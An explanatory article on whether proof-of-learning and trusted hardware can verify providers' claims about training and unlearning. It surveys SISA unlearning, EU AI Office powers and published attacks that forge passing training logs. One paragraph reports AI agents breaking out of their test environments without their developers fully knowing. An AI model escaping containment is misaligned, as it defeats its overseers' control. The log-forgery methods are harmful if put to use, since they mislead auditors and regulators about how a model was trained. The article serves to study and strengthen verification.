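# Proof-of-learning and trusted hardware: can enclave attestation make training and unlearning claims unforgeable?

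## Training claims and who writes the evidence for them

A machine-learning model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts in many small steps until the model does some task well. Anyone who obtains the weights can run and test the model, but can't tell directly from them who trained it, on which data, or whether the company later removed some of that data. Outsiders mostly have to take the word of the provider, the party that trained the model or serves it.

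Proof-of-learning and trusted hardware are two attempts to provide firmer evidence for a provider's claims about training. In proof-of-learning, the provider keeps a log during training, and a verifier, such as a regulator, auditor, customer or court, re-runs parts of the logged training to see whether the results match. Trusted hardware is a processor with a built-in signing key from the chip maker that it can use to sign statements about the programs it has run. Researchers have applied both ideas to training and to machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model.

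### How a training run works

Deep-learning models come almost without exception from some variant of stochastic gradient descent. The training program draws a small random batch of examples, measures with a loss function how wrong the model's outputs are, works out for every weight which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves each weight a little that way. With the average over the batch written out, one step in the account of Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, is:

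Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η · (1/m) · Σ ∇L(Wₜ₋₁; x, y)

Wₜ₋₁ and Wₜ are the weights before and after step t. L is the loss on an example x whose correct answer is y, and ∇L is its gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per weight. The sum runs over the m examples in the batch, and η, the learning rate, sets how far the weights move. An epoch is one full pass through the data set. With 50,000 examples in batches of 100, an epoch has 500 steps, so a run of 20 epochs has 10,000. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

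In this formula, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an example used early on has some effect on every later step. Each step is also repeatable. Given the checkpoint, the batch and the settings, someone else can redo the calculation and should get nearly the same weights. Small differences remain because different chips round and order their arithmetic differently, and these differences cause a good deal of trouble.

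Checking a record of such a run also takes some cryptography. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A commitment is a published hash that fixes a file without revealing it. If the provider hands over the file a year later, the verifier can recompute the hash and detect any change. These tools protect a record after it is made, but they can't show that it was true to begin with, because a provider can commit to and sign an invented log as easily as a real one.

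### Four claims a provider can make

People tend to run together several things that a provider might want others to believe about a model:

- "I did the work that produced these weights."
- "I used this data and this procedure."
- "I did not use that data."
- "I have removed that data."

Doing the work and using certain data are events that leave evidence, such as checkpoints, batches and settings, which the provider can produce and a sceptic can use to try to repeat the training. "I did not use that data" is an absence claim, a claim that something did not happen or does not exist, and the provider has no such evidence to produce for it. "I have removed that data" combines a claim that the provider retrained the model or edited its weights with a claim that nothing of the data remains in the model now in use and no copy of the old model remains on another server. Even a flawless record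 of the retraining would support only the first of these claims.

The line is a little less clean than the list suggests, because most people who hear "I used this data" take it to mean "and no other". *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer who shows that a data set contains nothing harmful or copyrighted. This guarantees nothing about the model, because the developer may have trained it on a different data set. In principle, a log can rule this out if it is true and accounts for every step from the first random weights to the final ones, since other data could not then have entered at any step. Such a log would therefore support an absence claim about one particular model. No comparable record exists of everything a company has stored anywhere, which is why "no copy remains" is harder to support than any claim about a single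 run.

### Who needs to believe them

Jia and colleagues intended proof-of-learning for two audiences. One is a court or other legal body faced with two parties who both claim to have trained a model, perhaps because one of them stole it. The other is a customer who trains a model on someone else's machines and wants to know that the workers did the computation correctly, rather than returning weights that took less computation to produce.

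Disputes over who did the training now happen, though not always in the form that Jia and colleagues expected. According to Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026), OpenAI told the US Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Proof that DeepSeek did the computation would not settle this dispute, because it could have computed every gradient step on its own chips and still have taken its examples from OpenAI's models. OpenAI would need evidence about what data went into the training batches.

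Regulators need to believe claims about data and procedure, and in 2026 one of them acquired the right to look inside. Since 2 August the AI Office of the European Commission has had powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It used them within the month, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* relates. One set of binding requests for information dealt with security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training content, partly so that copyright holders could find out whether a model had learned from their work. (A copyright holder is the natural audience for "I did not use that data".)

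If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows it to ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The access it requests may match or exceed what the provider's own employees have, and it may require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do.

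These powers are strong for examining a model as it is now, but weaker for establishing how it was trained. An evaluator who holds the weights can test the model at length, but the Commission can recover no more of the training history from them than anyone else can. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to demand information the foundation of the arrangement, because without reliable information on how providers trained their models, the AI Office cannot judge whether they comply. The providers supply that information themselves. The Act threatens fines for misleading answers, but fines deter only providers who think they could be caught.

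The Commission has already run into this dependence in a related matter, the incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. In November 2026 it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. A provider's records can therefore be wrong even when the provider is honest.

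The claim "I have removed that data" is addressed first to the person who asked for the removal. A case from April 2026 shows what such a person gets at present. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid passed user photos to Clarifai, a company that used them to train facial-recognition models. The US Federal Trade Commission settled with OkCupid in March 2026, and Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* notes that the settlement did not require any deletion. Clarifai deleted the material anyway. CNA's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* reports that Clarifai certified to the agency that 3 million photos were gone and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai did not answer when journalists asked how many models that was or how long they had been in use. Nobody accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and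 the certification may well be entirely accurate. But CNA mentions no outside check, and it is hard to see what one could have consisted of after twelve years, with the number of models unknown.

### What removing data from a model means

Deleting a photo from a database is easy, but deleting its effect on a model is hard because each training update starts from the weights left by the previous one. If the photo was in the batch at step 300, it changed the weights at that step, and the change carried into every later step. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that nobody has an efficient way to measure what one example contributed to the final weights, so its contribution can't simply be reversed.

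Exact unlearning avoids the problem by retraining the model, or the affected part of it, without the data. Because training is random, two honest runs on the same data end in different weights, so Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning by comparing distributions of models. A procedure counts as unlearning if the models that could result from training with the photo and then unlearning it have the same distribution as the models that could result from never having had the photo. Retraining from scratch trivially meets this standard, but it requires a full training run for every request.

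Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, and Aggregated training) to reduce the computation needed for retraining. The provider splits the data into separate shards and trains one sub-model on each in isolation. Within a shard, it adds the data slice by slice and saves a checkpoint before each new slice. The system answers queries by taking a vote among the sub-models. If somebody wants a photo removed from slice 30 of shard 7, the provider returns to the checkpoint saved before that slice and retrains sub-model 7 from there without the photo, leaving the other sub-models unchanged.

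The time SISA saves depends on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues found it 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 removal requests on a data set of purchase records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers, with a loss of less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy (counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's top five) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model that already had general training reduced that loss to about 2 points. The gain from sharding disappears once there are about three times as many requests as shards, because the requests then affect nearly every shard. In their survey *Machine Unlearning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023) add that SISA suits data that divide into independent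 pieces and may work poorly where a model has to learn from the interactions between them.

Approximate unlearning takes less computation than retraining. The provider changes the weights directly so that the model resembles one retrained without the data. In one method, amnesiac machine learning, the provider records during training how much each batch moved the weights, and on request subtracts the movements that involved the unwanted data. The subtraction takes almost no time, but some of the data's influence remains, because the later steps are left unchanged and the program computed them from weights that the data had already shifted. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) object that the data still played a part in producing the final weights, and that the person who asked for removal will find it hard to understand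 what the provider is promising.

Even exact unlearning does not let the user verify that their data was removed. Bourtoule and colleagues assume an honest provider who must still convince the user, and they treat the fact of retraining as the user's certificate. But the user does not observe the retraining, sees at most one new model, and cannot tell from that model alone which distribution it came from. Bourtoule and colleagues acknowledge that training on the same data can produce different weights, and that training on different data can produce the same weights.

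### The provider holds everything

The evidence for all four claims starts with the provider, which holds the data, the weights and the machines, and writes the log. An auditor who doubts a company's accounts can ask its bank for the balance, but no outside party keeps a comparable record of a training run. If the provider rents its chips, their owner may know how many ran and for how long, but that doesn't show which photos went into which batch.

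Who is supposed to be lying also matters a great deal. Jia and colleagues set out to stop an outsider who has the finished weights and even the data set, but doesn't know the random choices of the original run, such as the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. This outsider has to invent a whole training history that ends at those weights. In Thudi and colleagues' account, the adversary is the trainer, who has every checkpoint, batch and setting. A provider who wants to hide the use of some data already has a true history and needs to alter only the parts that reveal it. If the provider had to commit to the log during training rather than afterwards, it would at least have to decide on its lies before it knew who would complain.

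Researchers have proposed three remedies. In proof-of-learning, the verifier re-runs parts of the logged training and compares the results with the logged checkpoints. Alternatively, the provider can supply a mathematical proof that a stated computation on committed inputs produced the weights. The verifier can check this proof without seeing the inputs, but Reuel and colleagues warn that such proofs still require a lot of computation for large models. The third option is for the processor to sign a statement of which program it ran and on what inputs, using a key that the provider does not control.

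## How proof-of-learning checks a training log

Proof-of-learning checks a training run by repeating part of it. Jia and colleagues wanted a scheme that a company could adopt by adding logging to its training program, without changing the model or the training method. They also required that checking a log take, on average, no more computation than the training did, and that producing a false log that passes the check take at least as much computation as honest training. Cheating would still be possible under these conditions, but it would save no computation.

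The scheme takes an honest verifier for granted. The verifier decides how strict the check is and gets to see the training data.

### What goes into the log

While training runs, the program records four things, which Jia and colleagues call W, I, H and A:

- W is the list of checkpoints. The program saves the weights once every k steps, where k is the checkpointing interval.
- I lists the examples that went into each batch, by their position in the data set.
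- H holds a hash of the data in each batch.
- A holds the settings, such as the architecture, the loss function, the variant of gradient descent and the learning rate at each step.

The program drew the batches at random, but the log lists which examples were in each one. As Thudi and colleagues point out, a re-run should then in principle differ from the logged checkpoint only because of noise from the hardware and low-level software.

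The hashes are for companies that don't want to publish their data. Such a company can hand over particular batches when the verifier asks, and the verifier checks those batches against the hashes. Without the hashes, a dishonest prover could publish a log first and then look for data that fit it.

When training ends, the prover encrypts the log with the verifier's public key, signs it, and publishes it or its signature with a timestamp, for example in a public ledger. Someone who later steals the model can't read the log or show an earlier date for a log of their own.

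The timestamp fixes the log only when the run ends, so the prover can revise any part of it until then. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a recent scheme derived from proof-of-learning, requires the prover to publish a hash of the checkpoints at the end of every epoch, which leaves much less time to revise the log. The paper's experiments simulate this step without an actual ledger.

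### Where the weights started

Before re-running any steps, the verifier checks whether the first checkpoint is a plausible random initialization. Without this check, a thief could take a finished model, train it for ten more steps, log them, and claim that the stolen weights were the random starting point. Those steps would pass a re-run because they are genuine.

The prover therefore has to show where the starting weights came from. A program usually draws them from one of a few well-known distributions, such as a bell curve centred on zero whose width depends on the layer's size. The verifier uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the actual values with the claimed distribution. The test yields a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the claim were true. If the p-value for any layer falls below a chosen level, such as 0.01, the verifier rejects the log.

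The test is sensitive. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a small image-recognition network called ResNet-20 failed it after an average of seven training steps, when its accuracy was 10.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. A deeper network, ResNet-50, failed after a single step. So a thief can't pass off even a barely trained model as a random one without altering it first. However, a pass shows only that the values have the right spread, not that somebody drew them at random.

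Developers often start from an existing model instead. The prover must then supply a log for that model and every model before it, back to a random start. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. An honest chain's chance of passing is the product of its logs' chances, so if each of ten logs had a 95% chance of passing, the chain would pass only about 60% of the time. A company that builds on a downloaded model also depends on that model's maker having kept a log.

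### Re-running the largest updates

The verifier then goes through the log one epoch at a time. Call the change from one checkpoint to the next an update, so that each update covers k training steps. The verifier measures the size of every update in the epoch, sorts them, and re-runs the Q largest. For each of these, the verifier takes the following steps:

1. Load the logged checkpoint Wₜ.
2. Obtain the data for the next k batches and compare their hashes with the logged ones.
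3. Run k training steps with the logged settings, which gives new weights W′ₜ₊ₖ.
4. Measure the distance d between W′ₜ₊ₖ and the logged checkpoint Wₜ₊ₖ.

The update passes if the distance is no larger than the tolerance δ:

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

A single failure is enough to reject the log. The distance d is usually the ℓ2 distance, which is the straight-line distance in a space with one dimension per weight.

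Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest updates in order to catch a particular fraud. A thief trains a fresh model for a while, which provides a genuine random start, then jumps to the stolen weights and trains those a little further. Every step in this log is real except the jump. In their experiments a run had 78,000 steps, so a verifier who checked 200 of them at random would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump. But the jump is about as long as the distance between two unrelated models, far longer than any honest update, so a verifier who re-runs the largest update in each epoch will find it.

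Checking the largest updates works less well when a log contains many invented updates and none is unusually large. Nguyen and colleagues instead pick pieces of the run at random, using random numbers that become available only after the trainer has committed to the checkpoints. If a share s of the pieces is made up, and a made-up piece always fails when re-run, the trainer escapes n draws with probability at most (1 − s)ⁿ. With a tenth of the run made up, 29 draws catch the trainer at least 95% of the time. But random draws are bad at finding a single made-up piece in a long run. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, ten draws would include any particular piece with a probability of between 1.5% and 12%.

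Combining the two rules seems sensible. Jia and colleagues suggest adding some random checks, because a prover who knows Q may be able to steer which updates the verifier picks. Even both rules together would not give certainty, because a log is valid only if every update in it is valid. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) observes that nobody knows how to select a few updates whose correctness would guarantee the rest.

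### Why an honest re-run doesn't match

The tolerance exists because computers store each number with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

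The chips used for training, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), split a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that different chips combine the pieces in different orders, and that some round once and others twice when they multiply two numbers and add a third. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), Tensor Cores, the parts of a GPU specialised for multiplying matrices, add intermediate results in ways that vary between implementations. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) also lists software causes of variation, such as libraries that automatically choose between several algorithms for the same operation.

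Most training software has a deterministic mode, which makes one machine repeat its own results exactly. The guarantee does not extend to a different kind of chip. (Specially written operations can give identical results across chips, with some loss of speed.)

Training can magnify differences in the last digit. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network partway through training, changed the copy very slightly, and trained both on the same batches with all other randomness removed. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to leave the two networks with clearly different weights. This sensitivity fell quickly as training went on, so a rounding error near the start of a run probably alters the final weights far more than the same error near the end.

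### How large the error gets

Jia and colleagues measured reproduction error on two standard tasks. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in 10 classes, and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training pictures in 100 classes. Both models trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps.

A raw distance between two lists of weights is hard to interpret on its own, so Jia and colleagues divided it by a reference distance, d_ref, between two models with the same architecture and data that were trained to the end from different starting weights and with different batches. For ResNet-20, d_ref was about 71. Fang and colleagues found that the weights of such a model lie about 55 from zero, and two unrelated lists of weights at that distance from zero would be about 78 apart. A normalised error close to 1 therefore means that the re-run ended about as far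 from the logged model as an independently trained model would.

Re-running ResNet-20 step by step, starting each step from its own logged checkpoint, gave a normalised ℓ2 error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, gave an error of 0.955. The two runs differed only by noise from the hardware and low-level software, yet they finished almost as far apart as two unrelated models. Deterministic operations reduced this error to 0.569, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not reduce the error for ResNet-50.

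A verifier who had only the starting weights and the finished model could therefore learn very little by repeating the run. If the verifier starts from a logged checkpoint instead, each re-run can drift for only k steps. The drift is also fairly slow. With one checkpoint per epoch (390 steps), the error for ResNet-20 was still lower than the 0.569 from repeating the whole run with deterministic operations.

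### Choosing the tolerance

The verifier has to set δ above the largest error that an honest run produces and well below d_ref. For single steps on CIFAR-10, δ can be anywhere between about 0.001 and 1. Thudi and colleagues note that many different sets of weights lie within δ of any given checkpoint. The verifier accepts all of them, so a larger δ gives a forger more freedom.

As a rule of thumb, Jia and colleagues propose setting δ to the average size of a few training updates. With a checkpoint at every step, that tolerance is as large as the typical change between checkpoints, and later attacks on the scheme exploited such loose tolerances.

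Nguyen and colleagues instead measure the error relative to how far the weights moved:

e = d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) / d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ)

If the trainer did no work and logged the same weights twice, e is exactly 1, however little the weights should have moved. To set the tolerance, the verifier trains a separate model, re-runs pieces of that training and multiplies the largest error by ten. For a small image-recognition network, this produced tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84 in different trials, because the GPU did not repeat its calculations exactly. A tolerance of 0.84 still catches a piece of training that never happened, but little else. In one trial with a tolerance of 0.65, a piece passed although the simulated cheat had computed only 35 of its 50 steps. The check still rejected about 3% of the honest runs of this network.

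The measured error also depends on the machines used. In *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, a blog post about an early attack, Fang, Jia and colleagues defend the original error measurements. Other measurements were about ten times smaller, but the team could get errors that small only by creating and checking the log on the same machine. An auditor who tuned δ on a single machine might therefore reject honest logs created on other machines.

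In their longer paper, Fang and colleagues doubt that any constant δ is right for a whole run. The original scheme assumes the noise has the same distribution at every step, an assumption they call oversimplified. They prove that, whatever share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept, each step has a smallest tolerance that achieves it. Finding that tolerance is an open problem because the noise depends on the prover's hardware and software.

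### What a check costs

Suppose the prover saves a checkpoint every 12 steps (k = 12) and the verifier re-runs one interval between checkpoints per epoch (Q = 1). In the CIFAR-10 experiment, which has 200 epochs and 78,000 steps, the verifier would repeat 2,400 steps, or 3.1% of the training.

The share of the data that the verifier needs to see is much larger. Jia and colleagues give its expected value, for E epochs of S steps, as:

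1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ

In any one epoch, an example has a 12/390, or 3.1%, chance of being in a batch that the verifier re-runs. The program reshuffles the data every epoch, so the chance that an example is in none of those batches over 200 epochs is only about 0.2%. The verifier therefore sees about 99.8% of the data while repeating only 3.1% of the training. If the run had a single epoch, the verifier would see only 3.1% of the data.

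This is a serious drawback for a company with confidential data. The hashes let it delay showing the data, but not avoid it. Jia and colleagues suggest the two parties could use multi-party computation, a cryptographic method for computing a joint result without revealing the inputs, but this would add to the computation the check requires.

The prover also has to store E·S/k checkpoints. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so at 4 bytes per weight a checkpoint takes 1.1 megabytes. The formulas then give the following for Q = 1:

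| Checkpoint saved every | Checkpoints | Storage | Steps re-run | Data shown to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 (0.3%) | 40% |
| 12 steps | 6,500 | 7 GB | 2,400 (3.1%) | 99.8% |
| 390 steps (one epoch) | 200 | 0.2 GB | 78,000 (100%) | 100% |

Jia and colleagues point out that developers commonly save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, so a log need not take any extra storage. This is true, but an epoch then contains only one update, and the verifier has to repeat the entire training run to check the log. Cheap storage and cheap checking pull in opposite directions. (Storing the weights at half precision does save half the space, with little effect on the error.)

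Storing the checkpoints becomes a problem for large models. Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, and released a checkpoint for every 100 steps. At 4 bytes per weight, each checkpoint would take 6.4 gigabytes. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights would take 4 terabytes, and 6,500 of them would take 26,000 terabytes.

These figures count only the weights. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, also keeps two running averages for every weight, and the verifier can't re-run a step without them, so a full checkpoint is about three times as large. Nguyen and colleagues needed 3.8 gigabytes to store every checkpoint of a network with 500,000 weights. In their version, the trainer can delete most of an epoch's checkpoints after a random draw selects the ones the verifier needs. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. They warn that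 if the number of draws is fixed, a trainer who sees each draw will know when the checking is over and can invent the rest of the run. If the verifier instead checks the largest updates, the trainer can't delete any checkpoints early, because the verifier needs all of them to find those updates.

The 3.1% also leaves out the computation needed to estimate d_ref, which requires training models to the end more than once. The verifier in Nguyen and colleagues' scheme trains a full reference model, partly to set the tolerance, and verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining. Re-running the drawn pieces accounted for less than 1.5 seconds of the verification time. Several runs with the same settings could share one reference model, but this would be of little help to a regulator checking a single very expensive run.

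### Why a false log should be expensive

Jia and colleagues considered an outsider who has the finished weights but doesn't know the random choices of the original run. They argue that this forger can't save any work over honest training, using one argument about entropy and another about running gradient descent backwards.

The entropy argument starts from the training step with a noise term added:

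Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η∇Lₜ + zₜ

Here ∇Lₜ is the average gradient over the batch and zₜ is the noise from the hardware and low-level software. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits. Jia and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if the noise is independent from step to step and always has the same distribution, every step adds the same amount of entropy, so the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. If each step added just one bit, a run of 78,000 steps would have 2⁷⁸⁰⁰⁰ equally likely paths, so retraining has practically no chance of retracing the original path, even with the original batches.

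This fits the error of 0.955 for a repeated run, but it rules out only an exact copy of the original log. A forger can use any history that ends at the stolen weights and passes the check, and the number of possible histories does not measure how hard it is to find one that passes.

Security also depends, a little oddly, on noise that the verifier would rather not have. Jia and colleagues welcome the prospect of random-number generators that would remove most of this noise, since the verifier could then use a smaller tolerance. But by their formula, entropy would stop growing if the noise disappeared. The forger's only remaining obstacles would be the prover's secrets, which are the starting weights and the batches.

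The argument about running training backwards applies to forgers who look for a different history that ends at the same weights. To go back one step from the weights Wₜ, the forger has to find earlier weights Wₜ₋₁ from which one training step leads to Wₜ. But the gradient in that step depends on Wₜ₋₁, which the forger doesn't know yet. There is no known formula for solving this in a deep network, so the forger has to guess Wₜ₋₁, compute the gradient there, check how far the result is from Wₜ, and try again. Each guess takes about as much computation as a training step, so going back one step takes at least as much as going forward one.

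Jia and colleagues tried reversing training on LeNet-5, a very small network that recognises handwritten digits. Going back 50 steps took at least ten times as many gradient computations as training. Taking bigger steps to save work didn't help, because with learning rates above 0.0001 the error grew quickly after a few steps. On ResNet-20, the reversed steps had a normalised error of 0.048, compared with 0.001 for honest steps. A verifier would detect the forgery from this error only if it had set the threshold δ below 0.048. The weights at the end of the reversal also failed the test for random initialisation, with a lowest p-value of around 10⁻²⁸.

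A forger can also work forwards, by training a new model with an extra loss term that pulls its weights towards the stolen ones. The log would then have to include that term, which contains the final weights. Jia and colleagues block this attack by accepting only training methods from a public list.

These results differ in strength. Theorem 1 is proved, but only under the assumption about noise that Fang and colleagues later called oversimplified. Theorem 2 states that the backward process has at least as much entropy as the forward one, and strictly more if several predecessors could have led to the same weights. Jia and colleagues expect deep networks to meet that condition but did not prove it. They explicitly conjecture that reversing a training run always takes at least as much computation as the run itself, and support this with the experiments on small networks. Even a proof of the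 conjecture would apply only to forgers who try to reverse gradient descent, not to those who write down checkpoints that no training produced but that still fall within the tolerance.

Fang and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the original scheme, traced the general problem to learning theory. A deep network has many sets of final weights that work about equally well, and many paths lead to each of them. Researchers don't know whether finding a valid path to one of these sets takes less computation when the set is already known. Fang and colleagues conclude that until this is better understood, nobody can build a provably robust version of the check.

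## How false training logs pass the check

About five months after Jia and colleagues released their scheme, another group claimed to have beaten it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported that they could produce spoofed logs, which pass verification although their author did less work than honest training needs. Fang and colleagues replied that these attacks worked only under favourable conditions, and then published simpler and much cheaper ones of their own. They traced the weaknesses to three assumptions behind the check:

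- **Reproducibility:** an honest update, re-run with the same data and settings, ends within a small fixed distance of the logged result.
- **Representativeness:** there is a small set of updates whose validity guarantees that all the others are valid too.
- **Cheapness:** nobody who has the finished weights can make a valid log for them with less computation than honest training takes. (The name is confusing, since the assumption is that cheap logs don't exist.)

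The forger in this analysis has the finished weights but no record of the original run. The forger also knows the tolerance δ, the number Q of updates that the verifier re-runs per epoch, and the rule for choosing those updates. A provider that invents a history for its own model is in at least as strong a position.

### The first attack and the reply

An adversarial example is an input, such as a picture, altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model give a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues altered training pictures in the same way, so that training on them would have a chosen effect on the weights. This attack falls within the original threat model, in which Jia and colleagues assumed that a forger can modify the training data.

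The simplest version of the attack trained a fresh model for a while and then tried to reach the stolen weights in one jump, using a single batch of altered pictures. It failed. On CIFAR-10, after about as much computing time as honest training, the spoofed log had a normalised ℓ2 error of 0.28, against 0.03 for an honest log. Fang and colleagues couldn't get this attack to converge either. They also wrote that nobody had evaluated it, although a version of Zhang and colleagues' paper contains the figures above. They argue that altered pictures can produce only a tiny part of all possible updates, because a CIFAR-10 picture consists of only 3,072 whole numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 has 270,000 entries. But a batch of 128 pictures contains about 393,000 numbers, which weakens this argument.

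The forged logs that passed had no sudden jump in the weights. Zhang and colleagues invented checkpoints so close together that neighbouring ones lay within the tolerance, and altered the training images so that training on them hardly moved the weights. A re-run from one checkpoint therefore ended almost where it had started, close enough to the next checkpoint to pass. They also exploited a gap in the test of the starting weights, which measures the spread of the values but not which value sits where. The forger could therefore arrange properly distributed values to lie as near as possible to the stolen weights.

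Because the pictures had to be altered, each step of the spoofed log needed about 31 gradient computations, against one for an honest step. The honest run had 78,000 steps, so the forger saved work only if the spoofed log had fewer than about 2,516 (78,000 / 31). In measured time, the attack succeeded with 1,000 to 4,000 steps on CIFAR-10, but only with 1,300 to 1,700 on CIFAR-100. A variant that altered many batches together widened these ranges to 1,000–6,000 and 1,500–4,000.

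The reply, a blog post by Fang and colleagues, focused on the checkpointing interval k, which they argued the verifier should choose. Zhang and colleagues had saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and, on CIFAR-100, used a tolerance of 0.1, which is a tenth of the distance between two unrelated models. Fang and colleagues reported that the attack on CIFAR-100 failed when they set k to 10. In partial defence of Zhang and colleagues, their interval was already stricter than the one Jia and colleagues had suggested, which was one checkpoint per epoch, or every 390 steps. Still, an attack poses little threat if the verifier can stop it by changing one setting.

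Some attacks need no training data at all, so a prover can't prevent them by publishing hashes of the data instead of the data itself. These attacks appear in a longer paper by the group that wrote the blog post. In the post, the group had concluded that the known problems were easy to fix, because hashes would leave forgers with nothing to alter.

### Why a fixed tolerance proves little

Zhang and colleagues worked hard to find data that would produce very small updates. Fang and colleagues noticed that a forger can get the same effect by setting the logged learning rate close to zero, because the weights then hardly move whatever the data are. The verifier re-runs each update with the logged settings and has no independent evidence that anyone trained with them.

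Suppose that the starting weights and the stolen weights lie one reference distance apart, so that their normalised distance is 1. The forger fills the gap with evenly spaced checkpoints. An honest CIFAR-10 log with a checkpoint every 12 steps has 6,500 of them, so the forger uses the same number. The distance from each checkpoint to the next is then:

1 / 6,500 ≈ 0.00015

The verifier loads one of these checkpoints and re-runs 12 steps, which barely changes the weights. The next logged checkpoint is 0.00015 away. The tolerance δ in Fang and colleagues' experiments was 0.008, about 50 times as large, so the update passes. Every other update in the log passes too, so re-running all of them would not help the verifier. Even 125 equal steps would be enough to keep each one within 0.008.

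Lowering the tolerance δ doesn't solve the problem. To reject these updates, the verifier would have to set δ below 0.00015, but honest re-runs of even a single ResNet-20 step have an error of about 0.001, so the verifier would also reject honest logs. Saving checkpoints more often, which had stopped Zhang and colleagues' attack, makes this forgery harder to detect. With a checkpoint at every step, the forger can divide the distance into 78,000 parts of about 0.000013 each, nearly 80 times smaller than the honest error.

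Fang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against a verifier who re-ran every update. The spoofed logs all passed, with errors far below the tolerance. Making them took no training, only arithmetic on the weights for each checkpoint. According to the paper, this takes no more computation than one forward pass, the calculation by which a model turns an input into an answer. An honest training step takes about three forward passes, so forging a checkpoint that covers 12 steps takes less than 3% of the honest computation. Hashing the data doesn't help, because the forger can commit to arbitrary data in advance.

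The published check doesn't flag a learning rate that is close to zero from the first step, though a person reading the log might question it. To set a minimum, a verifier would need to know which learning rates are reasonable for the model. Testing whether the checkpoints lie on a straight line wouldn't solve the problem either, because a forger can use any path with closely spaced checkpoints. Jia and colleagues had also suggested testing the accuracy of intermediate checkpoints, but Zhang and colleagues made accuracy in their spoofed logs rise much as it does in real training.

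### A tolerance scaled to the update

The repair that Fang and colleagues tried was to compare the error with the size of the update. Let g be the logged update and g′ the one that the verifier gets by re-running it. The new check accepts the update if:

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

The double bars stand for length, and α is a constant, which Fang and colleagues set to 1. In an honest log, g and g′ are nearly the same and both are much longer than the noise, so the update passes. In the spoofed log, the length of g is 0.00015 and that of g′ is almost zero. This makes the left-hand side about 0.00015 and the right-hand side almost zero, so the verifier rejects the update.

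The new rule also takes direction into account. If α is 1, the difference between the two updates must be the shortest side of the triangle they form, so the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees. Under a fixed tolerance, two short updates could point in opposite directions and still pass. Fang and colleagues argue that noise in honest training is unlikely to reverse an update, because training would not work if this kept happening.

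With the scaled tolerance, the verifier rejected both the new attack and Zhang and colleagues' older one on both data sets. Because it might also reject honest developers who train in very small steps, Fang and colleagues trained a model honestly with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual. Its log passed in all five runs. The relative error that Nguyen and colleagues later used in *SciCheck* is based on the same idea.

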